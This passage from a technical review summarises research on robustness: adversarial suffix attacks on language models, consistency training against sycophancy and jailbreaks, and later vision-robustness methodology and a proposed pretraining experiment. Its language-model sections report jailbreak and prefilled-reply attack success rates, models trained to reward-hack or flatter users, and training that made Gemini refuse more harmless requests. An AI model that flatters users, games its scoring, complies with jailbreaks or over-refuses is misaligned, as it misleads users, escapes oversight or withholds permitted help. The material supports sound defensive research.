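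Fu and Barez then measured how often a judge model preferred an answer to GPT-4's answer to the same request, taking the worst result over the paraphrases of each request. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised this worst-case win rate from 1.4% to 2.0% for Llama-3-8b, from 0.01% to 1.6% for Mistral-7b and from 0.04% to 4.0% for Llama-2-13b, though the Llama-2-13b result comes from only 40 requests. The best-case win rates were still between 37% and 50%, so wording still mattered a great deal. On Llama-3-8b, simply training the model to give matching outputs for paraphrases did better in the worst case (3.1%) but lowered the average win rate from 15.4% to 11.6%.

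### Whether scale helps

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are harder to fool. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models to classify text in six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, comparing chatbot answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four. An automated attack then added a short string of tokens to the end of each input without changing the correct label. The score was the share of correct classifications that the attack made wrong.

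Larger models did not reliably resist the attack better. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. In the comparisons of image models, by contrast, larger networks mostly failed less often. All the Pythia models learned from the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so comparing them tests the effect of model size, not the effect of more pretraining data.

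In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size, though by less as models grew. Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests and found the larger models consistently harder to attack, which they attribute to the models' safety training.

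The robustness gained in this way depended partly on the position of the added string. The models had trained against strings at the end of the input. When the string appeared 90% of the way through the input, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it appeared at the start, no model reliably resisted it. Howe and colleagues measured only outputs, so their results don't establish whether larger models have more invariant activations.

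### Copying activations from a clean prompt

Activation patching tests more directly whether invariance inside a language model changes its behaviour. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations, and writes them over the activations for a second prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied this to pairs of prompts: a "clean" multiple-choice question and a "wrapped" version that added a hint towards a wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, resisted the hint 49% of the time without patching, 86% with the clean activations copied in at every layer, and 65% with them copied in at layer 20 alone. The copying stopped when the model began to answer, so the hint could still influence the answer after that. Some of the remaining errors may also have been ordinary factual mistakes.

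Patching requires a clean version of every prompt, which nobody has in normal use. Activation consistency training (ACT) therefore trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. The loss is

E_{t,l} ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_θ₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the residual stream at token position t after layer l, θ stands for the weights in training and θ₀ for the original weights. E is the average over layers and matching positions. The target is fixed, so the model can't lower the loss merely by shrinking all its activations.

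Training on every position made the models unstable, so Irpan and colleagues applied the loss only to the longest run of tokens shared at the end of both prompts. For example, if the clean prompt is a question and the wrapped prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before it, the loss covers only the question. This makes ACT less effective against wrappers that put text at the end.

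They compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method that trains on the model's outputs. BCT saves the original model's answer y to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt x, by minimising −log p(y | x). The table gives the percentage of wrong suggestions that each model resisted and the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on one set of harmful requests.

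| Model | Resisted, original | Resisted, ACT | Resisted, BCT | Jailbroken, original | Jailbroken, ACT | Jailbroken, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

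ACT and BCT did about equally well against sycophancy, and BCT was far better against jailbreaks. But BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious. Gemini answered 98% of these before training, 95% after ACT and 73% after BCT.

Irpan and colleagues also tracked the activations of Gemma 3 4B during training against sycophancy. Under BCT, the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts rose, although the model became better at resisting suggestions. They did not normalise the distance, so part of the rise could be due to the activations growing overall.

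### Which activations to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods that enforce consistency in other parts of the model. MLPCT matches the activations inside each layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and AttCT matches the attention weights between tokens. The study compared both with ACT and BCT on several kinds of failure, in models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

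Matching activations worked well when the problem came from text wrapped around an otherwise identical question. On one test, AttCT cut the influence of suggested answers to about 2% of its original level. Matching activations worked badly when the problem developed during the reply. One example is frustration, where Gemma's responses come to resemble distress after a user has rejected its answers many times. BCT nearly eliminated these responses, while all three methods that match activations made them more common. Another example is the prefilled reply, where an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. BCT stopped this attack completely. The other methods had almost nothing to correct, because they compare activations over the prompt and the attack lies in the reply.

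Training against one failure also changed others. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, where lower is better in every column. The first column is relative to the original model, the second is the share of successful jailbreaks, the third is a frustration score from 0 to 10, and the last is how much prefilled replies increase compliance.

| Training | Suggested answers | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefilled replies |
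|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT against suggested answers | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against frustration nearly doubled the success rate of jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. BCT against jailbreaks reduced every problem in the table except jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues caution that transfer involving jailbreaks varied between models.

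The three methods that match activations seem to work in much the same way. Training with any one of them also lowered the losses of the other two, but training with BCT did not lower these losses. In Gemma 3 4B, copying one activation from the middle of a model trained to match activations into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on the questions that training had fixed.

### Invariance to the wrong target

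Consistency training uses the model's response to the clean prompt as the target. If that response is bad, training can spread it to more prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only the harmful requests that the model refused in their clean form.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already misbehaved. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to misbehave in one of four ways, which gave 108 models. They then applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT, in 602 runs and compared the rate of misbehaviour before and after.

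ACT and BCT cut reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) by an average of 55 and 49 percentage points, respectively. Each also cut emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad data) by about 17 points. But they raised sycophancy by 19 and 10 points. ACT lowered sycophancy in only 10% of its 20 runs. BCT lowered it in 35%, a result that could be due to chance.

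Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to their sycophantic models, which already flattered the user before consistency training. The clean responses therefore often contained the flattery that the training was supposed to remove. In the terms used for images, the reference model had the wrong invariances. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their example of a clean prompt only asks for a calculation and contains no user opinion to agree with. They also found that sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of praise while reward hacking took many forms, and they suggest that consistency training reinforces stable behaviour and weakens behaviour that varies.

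Normal post-training may protect models from becoming more sycophantic under consistency training. Across the methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama 3.1 models but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in versions already trained to follow instructions.

Even a well-behaved starting model can learn to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with ACT, AttCT, BCT and a fourth method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). The fourth method rewards a model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the suggestion. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of right suggestions by about as much. On questions that a model got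 wrong by itself, the fall was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger for right suggestions than for wrong ones. This is excessive invariance in text. The training objectives explain it, since each reaches its minimum when the model ignores the suggestion entirely. Changing BCT's targets to take account of whether the suggestion was right mostly made the training less effective.

The position of the suggestion also mattered, much as it did for Howe's added strings. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. ACT cut how often Llama followed wrong suggestions by 82% when they came before the answer options, but by only 17% when equally persuasive ones came after.

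Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads through which suggestions in the prompt influence the answer. An earlier study had found that these heads were already present after pretraining, and they still had this effect after consistency training. Resetting them to their activations on the prompt without the suggestion corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. For ACT and AttCT, most of the improvement came from changes in the layers before these heads, which suggests that training weakened the signal reaching them but left the pathway intact.

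## How to test whether pretraining makes features robust by making them invariant

Consistency training changes a model's invariance on purpose, which makes its effect on behaviour fairly easy to trace. Studies of pretraining rarely have that advantage. They usually find that networks with more pretraining do better on shifted data, sometimes find that the same networks are more invariant, and infer that one produced the other. This inference combines four statements, each of which can fail separately:

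1. More pretraining raises invariance. A refutation would be that sensitivity stays level, or rises, as the pretraining set grows.
2. More pretraining raises robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. A refutation would be that networks with more pretraining stay on the same line as the others, just further along it.
3. Of two networks with equal ordinary accuracy, the more invariant one tends to be more robust. A refutation would be no relation, or a reversed one, in a sample large enough to detect a useful effect.
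4. The gain in robustness passes through invariance. A refutation would be that changing invariance directly leaves robustness where it was, or that the gain from pretraining persists when all the networks are equally invariant.

Work on shape bias suggests that the fourth statement can fail even when the others hold, because invariance could be a by-product and not the cause of robustness. Shape bias is the tendency to recognise an object by its outline rather than its texture. Training on restyled pictures improved robustness to corruptions, and one hypothesis was that a stronger shape bias explained the gain. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this and concluded that shape bias was mostly an unrelated by-product, and that restyling worked because it is a strong form of augmentation. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship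 Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that as shape bias increased, robustness to changes of style usually rose while robustness to noise fell.

### Holding accuracy fixed

More accurate networks tend to be both more invariant and more accurate on shifted pictures, so invariance and robustness will correlate even if neither affects the other. Partial correlation removes this shared part. One fits a line that predicts invariance from ordinary accuracy, fits another that predicts robustness from ordinary accuracy, and correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With I for invariance, R for robustness (here, accuracy on shifted data) and A for ordinary accuracy, the result is

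r(I,R given A) = [r(I,R) − r(I,A)·r(A,R)] / √[(1 − r(I,A)²)(1 − r(A,R)²)].

Suppose invariance and robustness correlate at 0.9, roughly as Deng and colleagues found across 150 models, while invariance and accuracy correlate at 0.9 and accuracy and robustness at 0.95. The partial correlation between invariance and robustness, controlling for accuracy, is then (0.9 − 0.9 × 0.95) / √(0.19 × 0.0975) ≈ 0.045 / 0.136 ≈ 0.33. Before controlling for accuracy, invariance accounts for 81% of the variation in robustness (0.9 squared). Afterward, it accounts for about 11% of the variation that accuracy leaves unexplained.

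The result is also sensitive to small changes in the first correlation. If that correlation were 0.86 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.04, and if it were 0.94, the partial correlation would be 0.62. With 150 independent networks, a partial correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.47, but with 20 networks the interval is −0.15 to 0.68, which includes zero. The 150 released networks are not independent, so their interval would be wider than 0.18 to 0.47.

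The partial correlation measures only whether invariance predicts any robustness that accuracy doesn't. It can be low even when invariance helps. If invariance also makes a network more accurate on ordinary pictures, holding accuracy fixed removes part of its effect.

### Test pictures in the pretraining data

A network can do well on shifted pictures because it trained on very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such overlap in LAION-400M, the web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. It contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. CLIP correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION-400M, and 35% of those that had nothing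 similar there.

They then retrained CLIP after removing every web picture that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's nearest ImageNet training picture. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so these close matches explained little of CLIP's advantage.

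However, the test removed only the closest matches, so if the test picture was a sketch of a dog, many sketches of other animals stayed in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of one of the pruned sets still consisted of renditions (drawings, paintings and the like). The researchers labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained classifiers to sort the rest, and assembled 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. Several test sets also mixed photographs and renditions, so they removed the misplaced pictures.

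CLIP trained only on the photographs scored 17.8% on renditions, against 39.6% for CLIP trained on 57 million randomly chosen web pictures. Swapping 13 million of the photographs for renditions raised the score to 40.8%. Accuracy on photographs was between 37% and 40% in all three cases. Training without renditions lowered accuracy on renditions by about the same proportion at every dataset size from 4 to 57 million pictures, which suggests that more photographs would not have closed the gap.

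The two studies are compatible, since near-copies and pictures of the same general kind are different forms of overlap. A test of pretraining has to exclude both, which is feasible for drawings but much harder for photographs such as those in ImageNet-A. Overlap can also raise robustness without a gain in invariance, as in the earlier example of the snowy terriers.

### Baselines for networks with different training data

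The baseline for effective robustness normally uses accuracy on ImageNet as the ordinary accuracy. That is reasonable for networks trained on ImageNet, but it is less clear what should count as ordinary for a network trained on captioned web pictures. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this choice can change which networks look more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, using the re-collected ImageNet test set as the shifted data. The YFCC models looked more robust when shifted accuracy was predicted from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was predicted from accuracy on YFCC pictures.

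The cause is that a network does relatively badly on test pictures that don't match its training data. The line then predicts a low shifted accuracy for it, and the network beats the prediction easily. Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from both accuracies at once:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b.

Here x and y are a network's accuracies on two test sets, one matching each kind of training data. The constants w₁, w₂ and b come from a fit across many networks. Rescaling the accuracies with logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) makes the points lie close to a plane.

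With this baseline, most of the advantage of web pretraining disappeared. CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points by the usual method and 0.00 by the new one. On renditions, the plane explained 98% of the variation in shifted accuracy among the ImageNet and LAION models, compared with 22% for the usual line. For larger downloaded CLIP models that were not used in the fitting, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on renditions.

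The correction, which holds accuracy on a LAION test set fixed, may remove some of what a user would call robustness. LAION contains drawings, so a test set sampled from it probably does too, and accuracy on that set partly measures skill with drawings. Someone choosing a model for drawings cares about the shifted accuracy itself, but testing whether web pretraining produces a general ability to cope with unfamiliar pictures requires the correction. Shi and colleagues note that their method requires knowing what every network was trained on, which rules out models with private training data.

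### Too many choices and too few seeds

An invariance score depends on the choice of layer, distance and transformations, and earlier sections showed that each choice can change which network scores better. A team that tries three layers, three distances and six transformations has 54 scores. If pretraining had no effect, two or three of them on average would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The simplest protection is to choose one main score before training and report the others too.

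Networks that differ only in their random seeds can perform similarly on ordinary data but very differently on shifted data. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used 100 copies of the language model BERT that another group had fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on one set of trick sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. A difference between one network with little pretraining and one with a lot could therefore easily come from the seeds rather than the pretraining. Both pretraining and fine-tuning need several seeds, because ten fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network still count as a single pretraining run.

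### Checking the measure itself

An invariance score can also be wrong in ways that testing more networks won't fix. Some checks need only networks whose invariance is known in advance. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for measures that compare representations, calls this approach grounding by design. Researchers build groups of models that should differ and see whether the measure tells them apart. To check an invariance score, they could train networks with and without rotated pictures. The score should clearly separate the two groups.

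Testing networks with random weights shows how much invariance comes from the architecture. Sensitivity is undefined for a network that gives every input the same representation, because both distances in the ratio are zero. Reporting the two distances as well as their ratio covers this case too.

Fixed preprocessing needs its own control. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* shows this with a small transformer trained on spectra, which are measurements of how a sample scatters light. Training randomly varied the scale and offset of each spectrum, either before or after a fixed normalisation step. When the variation came after normalisation, the features' relative movement fell from 0.334 to 0.041. When it came before, normalisation cancelled it before it reached the network, and the movement stayed at 0.336. The training loss declined smoothly in both cases,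 so it did not reveal the difference.

Kvinge and colleagues designed their score to be separate from accuracy, so features can have a low deviation and still be useless. A linear probe on the frozen features shows whether they retain class information, and it should also test classes that were not in the pretraining data.

Good accuracy can't replace a direct measurement of invariance either. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* proves that predictions determine a property of the representation only if every combination of feature extractor and head that makes those predictions has the property. Invariance doesn't meet this condition, as the paper's enlarged representation showed. An easy control is to append a number to the features, such as the picture's tilt angle, and recompute the invariance score. If the score changes a lot, a second score should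 count only movement along the directions that the classifier uses, which are the weight differences from the bound on label changes.

The most demanding check is whether the score predicts behaviour. Ding and colleagues set out a general procedure for measures of distance between representations:

1. Collect many representations that differ in seed, layer or training.
2. Take the one that performs best on some task as the reference.
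3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the gap in performance.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

A good measure responds to changes that affect performance and stays still under changes that don't. (They call these properties sensitivity and specificity, in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to the sensitivity score.)

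CKA, which STIR uses for its comparisons, did poorly on one such test. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They had to delete 97% of the directions before the CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two random seeds. By then a probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, passed the same threshold after about 85% of the directions were deleted. STIR could therefore miss losses in the directions that vary less, so it is worth recomputing it with another measure.

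On shifted data, the correlations were even lower. Across 100 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, the rank correlation between how far apart two networks' representations were and the gap in their accuracy on corrupted images was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. These measures compare networks with each other, while invariance scores compare one network's representations of different inputs, so this result doesn't directly show that invariance scores fail too. But researchers can test invariance scores the same way, by computing each network's sensitivity to rotation and its loss of accuracy on rotated images, then checking whether the two rankings agree, including among networks that differ only in their seed.

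More invariant features may not make a classifier more robust. In the study of spectra, a trained encoder left the features of two slightly different preprocessing methods about a third as far apart as normalisation alone did (0.054 against 0.163). But a classifier trained on data from one method and tested on data from the other did 21.7 points worse with the encoder's features than with the normalised data.

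### A concrete experiment

The experiment could use one architecture, say a ResNet-50, and pretrain it on sets of 100,000, 400,000, 1.6 million and 6.4 million labelled photographs. Each set contains the smaller ones, so that the effect of size isn't confused with the effect of drawing different pictures. Every network trains for the same number of steps, and the smallest and largest sets are also used with a second training length to check that the result doesn't depend on length. Five seeds per size give 20 networks, plus some with no pretraining.

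A second arm keeps the pretraining set at 400,000 images and varies its diversity. Each set combines the same 300,000 photographs with 100,000 rendered pictures of 3D objects. Only the range of angles, sizes and lighting in the rendered pictures differs between sets, from narrow to medium to wide. Within a set, every class must vary to the same extent, or the amount of variation could help identify the class. Five seeds at each of the three levels add 15 networks. This arm matters because Ramanujan and colleagues and Speicher and colleagues varied diversity in different ways, but neither group measured both invariance and robustness to a natural shift in the same networks.

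iWildCam's wildlife photographs are a good choice for the final task because new cameras create a natural distribution shift and pretraining is known to help. Before pretraining, the team removes near-copies of the test pictures from the pretraining data, along with all other pictures taken by automatic wildlife cameras. The baseline networks are trained from scratch on different fractions of the wildlife data.

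The team divides the transformations into three groups. It uses some, such as cropping and mirroring, as augmentations in pretraining, and others, such as blur and small rotations, to develop and check the score. It saves the rest, perhaps new backgrounds, night-time lighting and changes of pose, for the final measurement. Otherwise the score could reward a network for invariances that the team trained into it.

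The team measures sensitivity, probe accuracy and shifted accuracy on the frozen features, then again at several points during fine-tuning. The effect of fine-tuning is unclear in advance. Effective robustness rose and then faded during fine-tuning in the experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, but Ramanujan and colleagues saw no particular trend on iWildCam.

Everything up to this point is observation, apart from the pretraining itself. To test whether the gain passes through invariance, the team has to change invariance directly. It can take the finished networks with the least pretraining and train them a little longer with an added penalty,

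λ·‖g(t(x)) − g(x)‖² / C²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and C is the normalising constant from the sensitivity score. The aim is to match the sensitivity of the networks with the most pretraining. For the networks with the most pretraining, the team does the reverse and rewards features from which a small classifier can tell which transformation was applied. A control group gets the same extra training on the same altered pictures without the added terms. The last layer is then trained on frozen features, so that fine-tuning can't undo the change, and full fine-tuning follows as a separate test. In language models, activation patching can play the same role without further training.

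*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) ran roughly this test. It adapted CLIP models of the same architecture, pretrained on four different datasets, with a method meant to make their features invariant to the background. After ordinary training on matched data, accuracy on each model's worst group of images ranged from 64% to 87%, depending on the pretraining dataset. With the background-invariant method, it was above 91% for all four. Most of the difference due to pretraining disappeared once the method supplied the invariance. However, the four datasets differ in more than size, and the method may have helped in ways besides making features invariant.

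The table lists the outcome of the experiment that would support each statement, with a weaker result that is easy to mistake for it.

| Statement | Supporting outcome | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining raises invariance | Transformed copies move closer together, relative to unrelated pictures, under the unused transformations | The ratio falls only because unrelated pictures move apart |
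| More pretraining raises robustness | Accuracy on new cameras rises further above the baseline with each increase in size | Accuracy on old and new cameras rises along the baseline |
| More invariant networks are more robust at equal accuracy | The partial correlation is clearly above zero | The raw correlation is high |
| The gain passes through invariance | Raising invariance in the networks with little pretraining gives them most of the gain, and lowering it in the others removes most of it | The estimated effect of pretraining shrinks when a regression includes invariance |

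The two interventions can give different results. Suppose effective robustness is 1 point with the least pretraining and 7 with the most. If raising invariance in the least pretrained networks brings them to 5, and lowering it in the most pretrained networks brings them to 3, both results imply that invariance accounts for about two thirds of the 6-point gain. If raising it gives 5 but lowering it leaves the most pretrained networks at 7, invariance can produce robustness, but those networks have another source of it and don't depend on invariance.
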